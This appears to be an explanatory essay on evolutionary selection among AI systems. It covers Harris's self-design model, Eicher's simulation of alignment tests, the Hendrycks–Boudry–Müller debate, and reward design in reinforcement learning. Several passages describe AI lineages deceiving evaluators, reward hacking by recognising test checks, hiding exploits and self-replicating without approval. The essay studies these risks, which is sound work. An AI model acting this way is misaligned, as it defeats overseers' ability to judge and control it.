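Mirmomeni and colleagues used the Price equation to look for selection on particular traits, but it can also show when selection raises a population's average fitness. To derive the equation, let $x_n$ be the share of type *n* in the population, $f_n$ its fitness, and $z_n$ its value for some trait. A bar means an average over the population.

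Reproduction changes the share of type *n* from $x_n$ to $x_n f_n/\bar{f}$. If successors were exactly like their parents, the average value of the trait would therefore change by

$$\sum_n x_n\left(\frac{f_n}{\bar{f}}-1\right)z_n = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f,z)}{\bar{f}}$$

The bracket is each type's advantage over the average. If the successors of type *n* have an average value of $z'_n$ instead of $z_n$, we add that difference for every type, weighted by its new share:

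$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f,z)}{\bar{f}} + \sum_n \frac{x_n f_n}{\bar{f}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

This is the Price equation in its earlier form, with both sides divided by average fitness.

The fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, is a special case. Let the trait be fitness itself, and let every successor be an exact copy. The second term disappears, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

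$$\Delta\bar{f} = \frac{\mathrm{var}(f)}{\bar{f}}$$

A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. It rises until only the fittest of the original types are left.

If half of a population has a fitness of 3 and the other half a fitness of 1, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts a rise of 0.5. The fitter half produces three quarters of the next generation, which raises the average to 2.5 if successors are as fit as their designers. But if the fitter type designs its successors badly, so that their fitness is only 2, the second term is ¾ × (−1) = −0.75, and average fitness falls to 1.75. Selection still adds 0.5, but bad design subtracts more. Good design could also raise average fitness in a population with no selection.

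### Survival of the flattest

Inaccurate copying can also change which type wins. If one type leaves three copies of which 40% work, and another leaves two of which 90% work, the second grows faster because it leaves an average of 1.8 working copies rather than 1.2. Biologists call a version of this effect the survival of the flattest. They picture a landscape where each location is a genome and its height is that genome's fitness. Offspring of parents on a tall, narrow peak can easily land much lower, while offspring of parents on a low, broad hill mostly land nearly as high as their parents.

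Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth factor of a population living around one such peak:

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the height of the peak, *s* is its width, σ is the typical size of a mutation, and *d* is the number of traits that can mutate. The table compares two distant peaks with two traits each.

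| Size of mutations, σ | Tall, narrow peak (height 3, width 1) | Low, broad peak (height 2, width 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.81 |

With accurate copying, the population on the tall peak easily outcompetes the one on the broad peak. When mutations are ten times larger, the tall-peak population loses most of its advantage every generation, and the broad-peak population wins. Harris cites experiments in which viruses behaved this way. Similarly, an artificial agent that works only with an exact set of instructions might lose to a less capable one that still works after careless users edit its setup.

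The formula assumes that mutations go in every direction equally often. A system that designs its successor presumably aims for higher fitness, so Harris needed a different model.

### A tree of possible programs

Harris's model is a tree with one program at its root. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, without end. An exact copy of an earlier program counts as a new point on the tree. The number of programs that fit into one terabyte has more than two trillion digits. Nearly all of them would crash, but the number that could design successors might still be very large.

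Two quantities determine what happens on the tree. The first is $Q_{nm}$, the probability that program *m* designs program *n* if it manages to design anything. The second is the fitness function $f_m$, the amount of computing resources that people allot to the descendants of *m*. People control the second but not the first, because they can't choose what a program proposes, only whether to run it. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, then

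$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

To measure long-term success, Harris counts all the descendants that program *n* has after *s* generations, $Z_n(s)$, and defines the lineage exponent as

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

In each generation, the size of a lineage changes by a factor equal to the average fitness of its current members. The exponent is the geometric mean of those averages across generations. This extends the method for good and bad periods to a lineage whose members keep changing.

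Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | A's line | B's line | Average fitness of both lines together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (founders) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 1.99 |

B's line is larger from the third generation on, so a company that tested both lines for only two generations would choose A. A was three times as fit as B at the start, but its exponent is 1 and B's is 2. A could be much better than B at programming but worse at designing successors.

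No fixed number of generations is always enough to estimate the exponent, as is usual with long-run limits, and the exponent may not exist at all. Harris describes a lineage whose fitness alternates between 1 and 2, with each period so much longer than all the earlier ones combined that the long-run average never converges.

A program's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, since the program's descendants are the ancestor's descendants too. One poor design can therefore have permanent effects. In another of Harris's examples, the founder has a fitness of 1, and every program is equally likely to design a fitter successor or a less fit one. The first step changes fitness by ½, the second by ¼, the third by ⅛ and so on. A line whose first step is down can never get above 1, even if every later step is up, while a line that always steps up approaches 2. Every line that ever steps down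 ends up as a negligible share of the population.

### When fitness rises and when it doesn't

Without further assumptions, fitness in Harris's model does not necessarily rise. If each program designs exactly one kind of successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall to zero, because there is no variation for selection to act on. A weaker successor could sometimes be a necessary step towards a stronger one, though Harris admits that it seems odd for an intelligent system to design a less intelligent one.

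Fitness does rise to the highest reachable value if two conditions hold. First, the fitness of reachable programs has an upper limit. Second, every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies of itself. Harris calls this second condition η-locking.

The proof uses a fitness level slightly below the maximum. Locked copies above this level multiply faster than the corresponding rate. The rest of the population cannot grow that fast, because any unlocked program above the level keeps losing a fraction η of its successors to the locked group. The locked group therefore takes over, however close to the maximum the level is set, until nearly every running program is a locked copy that no longer designs anything new.

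In the example with A and B, suppose that 10% of every program's successors are locked copies of it. A's locked copies keep its fitness of 3, so A's line is ahead in every generation. By the fourth, A's line has 10.8 members on average and B's has 7.3. A company could get this effect by keeping a good model on file and continuing to run it, whatever its successors are like.

Under a weaker condition, which Harris calls η-preservation, every program has at least a fixed chance η of designing a successor no less fit than itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum. With a 10% chance and a maximum of 2, the guaranteed mean is 0.2, at which the population would shrink by 80% per generation. The guarantee is weaker because a successor as fit as its parent may still be a bad designer, while a locked copy keeps the gain permanently.

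The convergence result also requires each program's fitness to stay fixed. An old translation model may work exactly as it did two years ago and still lose its customers because a better one has appeared. The fitness function in Harris's model doesn't allow for this. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, competition between lineages and the merging of code from different programs.

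High fitness also differs from usefulness to people. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs depends smoothly on their fitness and has a lower limit, average usefulness converges on its value at maximum fitness. But even when 99.99% of a million running programs are close to maximum fitness, the other hundred matter if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

### Deception and objective tests

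Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allot resources:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts rise to their highest reachable values. For example, suppose two programs each get 2 units of resources for their work, but one gets another 0.5 by making its work look better than it is. If their successors are like them, the deceptive line grows 1.25 times as fast and is about nine times as large as the other after ten generations. A habit of sounding certain when guessing would be enough to cause this, even if nobody intended it and the program had no plan to deceive anyone.

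The result assumes that the two parts add together and that successors inherit them independently. It also applies only when evaluators are easier to fool than to satisfy. If people usually catch deceptive programs and stop running them, deception lowers fitness and selection works against it.

Harris suggests allotting resources by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. But Harris's proof applies to any second component that adds to fitness independently, so if we replace deception with skill at exploiting flaws in an automatic test, that skill will also rise to its maximum. For example, a coding system that gets resources for every check its program passes could gain by recognising the checks and returning the expected answers. Harris accepts that such reward hacking, or getting a high score in unintended ways, could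 continue, and claims only that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

Even this more modest claim holds only if people don't change the test. Once they notice that a score no longer tracks what they want, they will look for the systems exploiting it and revise the test. Systems that hide the exploit will then last longer, so selection will again favor deceiving people. Objective criteria help most where cheating is difficult, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. They help less when the goal is good medical advice, because someone first has to decide what counts as good.

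### Alignment tests as selection

Companies also test whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers want. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates what happens over many generations if such tests determine which models have descendants. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs" rather than a language model. Each belief has two numbers, one for how good it looks on the test and one for how much good it really does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if the first number is positive and the second negative. A model's fitness is the average test value of the beliefs that the test questions bring out, and models with higher fitness are more likely to become parents.

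In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies. The outcome then depends mainly on the correlation ρ between the two numbers. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

which is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when it is 0.8, and zero when it is 1. After selection with an uncorrelated test, 34.7% of beliefs were deceptive and the average true value was −0.03. With a perfectly correlated test, none were deceptive and the average true value was 0.40. Yet the average final test score was between about 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation. Anyone who saw only the scores could hardly have told these two populations apart. Stronger selection mostly made the population settle sooner, without much effect on where it settled.

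Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters (benign, neutral and deceptive). When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of those in the final population were deceptive. Selection may not explain all of this rise. Because the clusters overlap, some beliefs from the neutral and benign clusters also have a good test value and a negative true value, and the 31.8% figure includes them while the 10% figure does not.

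Mutation had a clearer effect. Under strong selection, it raised the average test score by 38%, from 0.698 to 0.962. But true value didn't rise with the test score. In the runs with mutation, true value was −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest.

Eicher also tried changing the tests. Replacing questions with ones that targeted common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 and left test scores about the same. Gradually improving the evaluator, so that test values tracked true values more closely, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant change in test scores. Eicher did not test these measures in pairs, so one of the three may have contributed little.

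The simulation supports Harris's result in a setting with no self-design, which suggests that imperfect tests are a problem for any lineage that developers select by score. The size of the problem for real models depends on the correlation between test results and real value, which Eicher set by hand.

### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

In Harris's model and Eicher's simulation, selection favours whatever the people in charge reward, even what they reward by mistake. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more generally that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

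Hendrycks's argument starts with ordinary business decisions. Companies give agents goals and constraints such as "don't break the law", and less responsible companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker constraint has more options, and even if it seldom uses them, it does better when they help, so other companies copy it. People also check agents less often as months pass without a mistake, and companies that insist on checking fall behind. Hendrycks therefore thinks it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic systems, because others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

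Whether the weaker constraint helps depends on enforcement. Suppose two advertising agents each earn $100 per job, but one job in a hundred offers an illegal shortcut worth an extra $200. The agent that takes the shortcut averages $102. If copies increase in proportion to earnings, its line will be seven times as large as its rival's after 100 rounds. But if the authorities catch one shortcut in ten and impose a $3,000 fine, the average falls to $99 and the honest agent's line grows faster.

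*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs is behaving selfishly, whatever its reasons. Hendrycks also makes the stronger claim that the most influential agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. This doesn't follow from the definition, because a system can gain influence at people's expense without any motive to do so.

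Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that breeders can favour docile animals. They object that he uses Lewontin's three conditions to show that selection will occur, but then predicts its results from blind selection in the wild. The result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could breed AI systems for lethality, as some breeders have done with fighting dogs.

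Hendrycks could reply that competition takes the choice away from the breeders. Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite commercial and national rivalry. Passengers preferred safe airlines, regulators set standards, and Pan Am's legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its developers understand it less well, but they note that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance works.

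The comparison with aviation is weakest for traits that evaluators can't see. Airlines can't hide crashes, so passengers and regulators usually punish dangerous airlines. But an AI system that gives bad advice may still get good reviews if the advice is persuasive.

Boudry and Friederich have two replies to the worry that AI systems will hide bad traits from their developers. First, a system that conceals its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. Second, a Darwinian explanation requires selfishness to build up over many generations without developers ever noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that to happen.

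The first reply works against deliberate scheming but not against the deception in Harris's model, which can start as an accidental habit that pleases evaluators. The second is stronger. In Eicher's simulation, deceptive beliefs became less common as the evaluator improved, which is the kind of response Boudry and Friederich have in mind. But improving the evaluator also lowered test scores, so a company that competes on scores might be reluctant to improve its evaluator.

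Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems that design their own successors would direct their own evolution with foresight, so selection still wouldn't be blind. This makes selfishness less likely to develop by the same route as in animals. But the outcome could be bad for people, because the systems would choose by their own criteria.

### How long people will stay in control

The debate continued in 2026 after *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve, and they think such systems may emerge soon. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selection will probably favour greater cognitive capacity, which may erode control and weaken alignment. This is a problem for the comparison with dogs, because most breeders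 weren't trying to breed dogs that could outwit people.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or artificial. He finds it strange that discussions of AI risk have neglected selection in favour of the idea that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself in order to achieve its goals. He thinks that idea rests on contested assumptions. But in a published comment on *Evolvable AI*, he says the paper overstates how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime.

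Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Developers can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, for example, 10,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. They also argue that systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use that leverage to gain the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation, which would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem. They cite reports of systems that have already replicated without explicit prompting, but accept that this did not result from evolution.

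They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This could justify strict rules even if Boudry is right about the timing, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

All sides agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without human control would be dangerous. Hendrycks expects competition to make people give up control over which systems spread. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and courts to keep dangerous traits unprofitable. Müller and colleagues doubt that the people breeding AI systems can detect those traits reliably enough, or that they will keep sole control over copying. These are mostly predictions about institutions and tests, so more evolutionary theory won't settle them.

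Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The average number of copies an agent makes in its lifetime ($R_0$) could provide one, if we count only copies that no person approved. If each unapproved agent starts an average of 0.4 others, the line from one escaped agent will average about 1.7 agents, including the first, before it dies out. If each starts an average of 1.1, the line can grow indefinitely, and if its members also vary in ways that their copies inherit, it can evolve without a breeder.

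## Whether fitness reveals what an agent is trying to do

A count of copies can show that a type of agent is spreading, but not what the agents are trying to do. Suppose agents that gathered energy left more copies than agents that didn't. Whether the remaining agents are trying to gather energy, or to leave copies, depends on what "trying" means. In this section, an agent is trying to achieve X if it picks actions because they lead to X, and would pick different ones if they stopped leading to X. By this definition, the cheap weeding robot isn't trying to sell well. Its line grew because farmers like low prices, but its software doesn't refer to prices, and it would pull weeds the same way if it cost ten times as much.

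### A common currency for food and danger

The inference is strongest in behavioural ecology, which studies how animals' behaviour suits their surroundings. A small bird in winter can feed in the open, where hawks hunt, or hide in a hedge and stay hungry. Food is measured in calories and danger in the probability of death, so a biologist must convert both into one unit to compare the options. The philosopher Spurrett quotes the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, who argued in 1986 that any attempt to explain behaviour by its evolutionary advantage has to find such a "common currency". They use reproductive value, which is the number of offspring an animal can expect to have from now on, given its present condition.

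Suppose a bird that survives the night can expect four more offspring. A hungry bird has a 60% chance of surviving the night if it hides now and a 95% chance if it feeds first. For a well-fed bird, the chances are 95% and 97%. Feeding carries a 5% risk that a hawk catches the bird before dark.

| Bird | Expected offspring if it feeds | Expected offspring if it hides | Highest hawk risk worth taking |
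|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hungry | 0.95 × 0.95 × 4 = 3.61 | 0.60 × 4 = 2.40 | 37% |
| Well fed | 0.95 × 0.97 × 4 = 3.69 | 0.95 × 4 = 3.80 | 2% |

The hungry bird should feed and the well-fed one should hide, because the same meal justifies a 37% risk of death for the hungry bird but only a 2% risk for the other. How much danger a meal justifies therefore depends on how hungry the bird is.

For a longer sequence of decisions, let $V_t(x)$ be the reproductive value at time *t* of an animal in condition *x*. If action *a* produces $b(x,a)$ offspring immediately and leads to condition $x'$ with probability $P(x'\mid x,a)$, then

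$$V_t(x) = \max_a\Bigl[b(x,a) + \sum_{x'} P(x'\mid x,a)\,V_{t+1}(x')\Bigr]$$

Death is a condition with a value of zero. A biologist can solve the equation backwards, from the last day of the animal's life to the present.

Reinforcement learning uses almost the same equation. If we replace offspring with reward, $V$ becomes a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect after each state. The agent prefers actions that lead to states with higher values. Learning agents usually also discount later rewards. A discount of 1% per step has the same effect on the expected total as a 1% chance of dying at each step.

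The two kinds of value are mathematically alike, but the agent may not be the one calculating them. Many learning agents calculate a value function and act on it, whereas in the bird's case the biologist does the calculation. The bird might follow a simple rule, "feed when hungry, hide when full", which gives the right answer in both rows of the table. We could test this by raising the hawk risk to 40%. Feeding would then give the hungry bird 2.28 expected offspring, fewer than the 2.40 it gets by hiding. A bird that weighed the risks correctly would hide, while one that followed the rule would still feed.

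Spurrett compares McNamara and Houston's argument with Shizgal and Conover's 1996 claim that resources must be represented on a single, common dimension. He notes that the arguments are similar enough, at least on the surface, to pass for versions of one argument. But a biologist can need a common unit to explain behaviour without the animal's brain containing one. The biologist's unit is evidence about the brain only if simpler mechanisms couldn't have produced the same choices.

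Selection sometimes pushes behaviour close to the calculated optimum. According to *Neuroethology of Decision Making* (2012), the pressure on a decision mechanism to follow that optimum is strong when the decision has a large effect on fitness. A bird that feeds at the wrong time every winter afternoon will soon die, but one that slightly prefers the worse of two berries may lose so little fitness that the preference persists through drift. Fitness as a common currency therefore predicts frequent, dangerous choices better than trivial ones, but even then it doesn't show what the animal represents.

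### Recovering a currency from choices

We can try to measure what an animal values instead of calculating what it should value. In *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) points out that physiologists study hunger, thirst and temperature separately, but an animal has to rank these needs when they conflict. He proposes that the animal uses pleasure as the common unit for comparing them, and that we can measure pleasure from the animal's choices.

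Suppose a rat can eat plain food in a warm room or sugared food in a cold one. We cool the second room until the rat chooses each room half the time. If this happens at 8°C with a little sugar and at 3°C with a lot, the extra sugar is worth five degrees of cold to this rat. We could measure the value of water, rest and safety in degrees too. These values should also be consistent. If the rat picks sugar over water, water over rest, and rest over sugar under the same conditions, no single scale can describe its choices.

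We could do the same with a booking agent by offering it pairs of flights. If it pays up to $20 more to arrive an hour earlier, and up to $40 more to avoid a change of planes, then avoiding a change is worth as much to it as arriving two hours earlier. We can describe what the agent pursues this way without counting its copies.

But choices can't reveal everything about an agent's reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. The same is true of a class of extra rewards called shaping rewards. For example, one weeding robot might get a point for each weed, while another also gets a point whenever it enters the field and loses one whenever it leaves. Ignoring discounting, the extra points cancel over every round trip, so both robots have the same best behaviour. Someone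 who watched two perfectly trained robots couldn't tell which had which reward.

Even a well-measured currency may differ from fitness. If the rat endures just as much cold for a calorie-free sweetener, it values the sweetness. A biologist who assumed that animals value whatever helps them reproduce would be wrong about this rat, although sweetness may have been an excellent guide to nourishing food for its ancestors.

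### Executing adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued from cases like this that organisms in general are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier organisms reproduce. Organisms do what their adaptations make them do, whether or not it still helps them reproduce.

The human taste for sugar is the usual example. Sugar was once scarce, so people who liked it sought out ripe fruit, got more energy and left more children. Their descendants inherited taste buds linked to the parts of the brain that learn from pleasant experiences, so they want more of the kinds of food they have just enjoyed. This doesn't involve any estimate of how eating a food will affect the number of children they have. Where sweets are cheap and plentiful, the same taste can make people ill, and it doesn't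 detect when bread lacks the vitamins that leaves and nuts used to provide.

Selection gave people a taste for sugar because that taste helped their ancestors reproduce. When surroundings change, eating sugar may no longer help, but people still follow the taste. They eat biscuits when they aren't starving, which someone deliberately trying to have as many descendants as possible would seldom do.

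Some people reply that this mixes up two kinds of explanation. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, only executed instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it was trying to win by executing them. They argue that organisms likewise try to maximise their expected fitness by executing adaptations. Organisms have limited time, energy and brain tissue, so they use shortcuts, and their "expectations" come from the world their ancestors lived in. On this view, a person who eats too many biscuits is still a fitness maximiser, but one with out-of-date expectations, just as a chess program with a bad opening book is still trying to win.

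The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because Deep Blue represented its goal. It examined possible moves, scored the positions they led to by how close they were to winning, and changed its move when the scores changed. Someone reaching for a biscuit doesn't score it by its effect on how many grandchildren they will have, and telling them that biscuits will reduce that number doesn't make the biscuits taste worse.

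The reply also risks explaining any behaviour. If a person who has ten children is maximising expected fitness, and a person who chooses to have none is doing the same with mistaken expectations, the theory doesn't predict what the next person will do. By contrast, the claim that people like sweet things predicts, for example, that they will buy a sweetener with no calories.

The reply is more convincing when conditions are close to those in which the adaptations evolved. A biologist can then predict how birds will respond to more hawks by calculating which response leaves the most offspring, without knowing anything about bird brains. Likewise, "it does whatever raises its score" may be a good summary of a robot controller while it runs in the simulator where it evolved. The summary becomes unreliable outside the simulator, where people most want to know what the controller is trying to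 do.

### What selection selects for

Both sides in this dispute assume that selection selects for fitness. Some writers on AI safety disagree, arguing that the target of selection is a trait and that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours it.

Suppose a breeder has 100 pale moths and 100 dark ones. She prefers pale moths, so she breeds from all of them but only half of the dark ones, and each moth she breeds from leaves four offspring. Pale moths therefore have a fitness of 4 and dark moths a fitness of 2. The breeder can tell us that she is selecting for paleness, and the fitness values measure how much she favours it. Soot and birds can give dark moths higher fitness without anyone choosing, and if the air becomes cleaner, pale moths will have the advantage again. On this view, natural selection has no constant target, because "the fitter moths increased" is true whichever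 colour becomes more common.

If that is right, people haven't failed to adopt the goal that evolution set them. Selection favoured a liking for sweet food, an interest in sex, affection for children and many other motives. Most people still have these motives and, like their ancestors, weigh them differently in different circumstances. This reasoning is hopeful for AI, because a developer who trains a system on one unchanging criterion would be more like the moth breeder than like evolution. The system might therefore keep to the criterion more reliably than people keep to genetic fitness.

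The strongest objection is that very few men try to become sperm donors, although a healthy man who cared about the number of his descendants could father dozens of children this way with almost no effort or expense. Men understand how reproduction works, so ignorance isn't the reason. Defenders of the argument answer that sperm banks didn't exist while human motives were evolving, so selection couldn't favour an enthusiasm for them. This is true, but in saying it they concede that the fitness of a behaviour today doesn't tell us whether anyone wants to do it.

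Contraception prompts a similar dispute because it seems to show that people pursue sex even when it no longer leads to children. Defenders reply that foragers also limited family size, sometimes by neglecting or killing newborns, so preferring a small family isn't new. Critics answer that contraception, unlike infanticide, avoids a long and dangerous pregnancy, so a motive that once led to several births could now lead to none.

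Much of this is a disagreement about how to describe the target, and evidence about selection can't resolve it. In a place that is always cold, selection equally favours "a thick coat", "a thick coat in the cold and a thin one in the heat", and "whichever coat leaves the most offspring". But if a switchable coat needs extra genes or energy, selection will favour the plain thick one. The history of selection shows that the animals' coats suited the cold, but it doesn't show whether those coats would thin in the heat.

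The same is true of a fixed training criterion, which weakens the hopeful conclusion about AI. A classifier that has seen huskies only in snow can score perfectly by detecting either the dog or the snow, even though the developer meant it to detect the dog.

Even when we identify the right motive, we may not learn much about future behaviour. The urge to blink is so specific that it is nearly the same thing as the action. Curiosity and the fear of death leave individuals to reason about what to do, so these motives can lead to things no ancestor did. People have probably always hated disease, but they set up factories and international agencies to eradicate smallpox only recently. Someone who had watched only what earlier people did could have missed the motive altogether.

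### More copies than whom?

"Selected to leave copies" is also ambiguous. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* asks whether natural selection favours a larger share of the population or just more descendants, and suggests that competition for a share is specific to species that reproduce sexually. A reply published with it points out that the original derivations of natural selection use absolute fitness, and that relative fitness is a convenient way to rewrite them when population size is constant.

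Changes in a type's share of the population aren't enough to infer its motives, because they don't show whether it improved its own work or sabotaged its rivals. Suppose each agent of every type leaves two copies. If one type improves its work and leaves 2.2 while its rivals still leave 2, its advantage over them is 10%. If it continues to leave 2 but sabotages its rivals so that they leave 1.8, its advantage is about 11%.

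A larger problem is that evolution as a whole appears to aim at different organisms depending on how we weight descendants. By number of individuals, a minute marine bacterium called *Pelagibacter* is probably among the most successful. By mass, plants make up most of life. By the energy each species controls, including power stations and engines, humans rank first by a wide margin. The theory provides no basis for deciding which weighting is correct.

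What a company's AI systems seem to be selected for also depends on how we measure success. Suppose a company's spam filter accounts for 90% of its systems' runs but only 5% of their computing power, while its coding agent accounts for 1% of the runs and 60% of the computing power. We could say that the company favours small systems if we count runs, or large ones if we count computing power. A biologist might object that fitness compares variants within a population, so comparing filters with coding agents makes no more sense than comparing bacteria with trees. That is a good reason to avoid asking what evolution as a whole is for. But two versions of the coding agent can still rank differently by number of runs and by computing power, so anyone who says "the company selected for success" has to say how they measured it.

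### Finding the best reward for a given fitness function

With artificial agents, we can avoid arguing about ancestors because an experimenter can write down both the fitness function and the reward, then see whether they should match. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) does this by treating the designer as a kind of evolution that can choose only what the agent finds rewarding. The agent spends its life learning to get that reward, and the fitness function scores that life.

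Let *r* be a reward function, *E* an environment drawn at random from some range, *h* the history of the agent's life there, and *F*(*h*) the fitness function's score for that history. The optimal reward is the one with the highest average score:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. One corner always had food and another always had water. These corners varied between environments but stayed the same throughout the agent's life. The agent could move, eat or drink, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. Eating stopped its hunger for one step. Drinking stopped its thirst, which then had a 10% chance of returning at each step.

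The fitness function gave one point for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry, and nothing for water. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| Agent's condition | Fitness points | Best reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
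| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalises thirst, which the fitness function doesn't measure. While the agent is hungry, as it nearly always is, thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they didn't eat often enough.

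Rewarding only eating should be enough in principle, since an agent that lived long enough could learn that drinking makes eating possible. But it has to discover this through a long chain of steps that bring no reward. The penalty makes drinking worthwhile immediately, though the agent still has to learn where the water is.

Even rewards with the same ideal behaviour produced very different results. The simplest reward based on fitness, which gave something for eating and zero otherwise, did very badly. A version that could also give a small negative reward for hunger did much better. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agent begins by expecting roughly zero from every action, so a slightly negative reward for one action makes untried actions look better and the agent explores more.

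Eating as much as possible is only part of what the best agent is trying to do. These agents choose actions by the reward they predict, and that reward depends on thirst as well as eating, so avoiding thirst is also one of their aims. If we removed the food for good, the agent could no longer score any points, but after adjusting it should stay by the water and keep drinking. In the same situation, an agent rewarded only for eating would have no reason to drink.

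A second experiment comes close to that test. Food appeared only in two closed boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave hungry agents a smaller penalty when a box was half open. Agents with this reward learned to open the empty boxes, and when the food arrived they were ready to eat it. Their fitness score was zero for the first half of their lives, while they pursued something else. An observer who assumed that they wanted only food would have struggled to explain this behaviour.

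### When a different reward helps

The gap can be much larger when the agent misunderstands its world. In a later experiment, Singh and colleagues put a simulated bird on a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, but the bird couldn't see it until they were on the same square. The bird planned its route with a model that used only its present sensations, so it couldn't remember which corridors it had just searched.

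| What the bird did | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---:|
| Planned with a reward for eating | 1.1 |
| Moved at random | 60.5 |
| Planned with the best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded for eating usually got stuck, because its model predicted worms where it had found them before. The best reward combined eating with doing things the bird hadn't done recently, and weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating. The novelty reward made the bird go round the corridors repeatedly, which made up for its poor memory.

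*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) explains why the gap arises. A bounded agent is limited in its memory, its planning or its model of the world, and a well-chosen reward can compensate. In the paper's experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a set number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm could require planning eight steps ahead. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. With eight or more steps, a reward for eating produced perfect behaviour. Between those extremes, the novelty reward helped greatly, sometimes as much as planning two steps further.

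The reward didn't remove the limit entirely. When the worm was invisible, the bird with the best reward ate about 65% as many worms as a bird that kept track of where it had looked.

Agents do not necessarily come to want fitness itself as they become more intelligent. Sorg and colleagues show that the fewer limits an agent has, the less a designer gains by giving it a reward that differs from fitness. But an agent that already values novelty doesn't stop valuing it when its memory is doubled. Shaping rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged, so even an agent with no limits could reach the highest possible fitness with a reward that differs from the fitness function.

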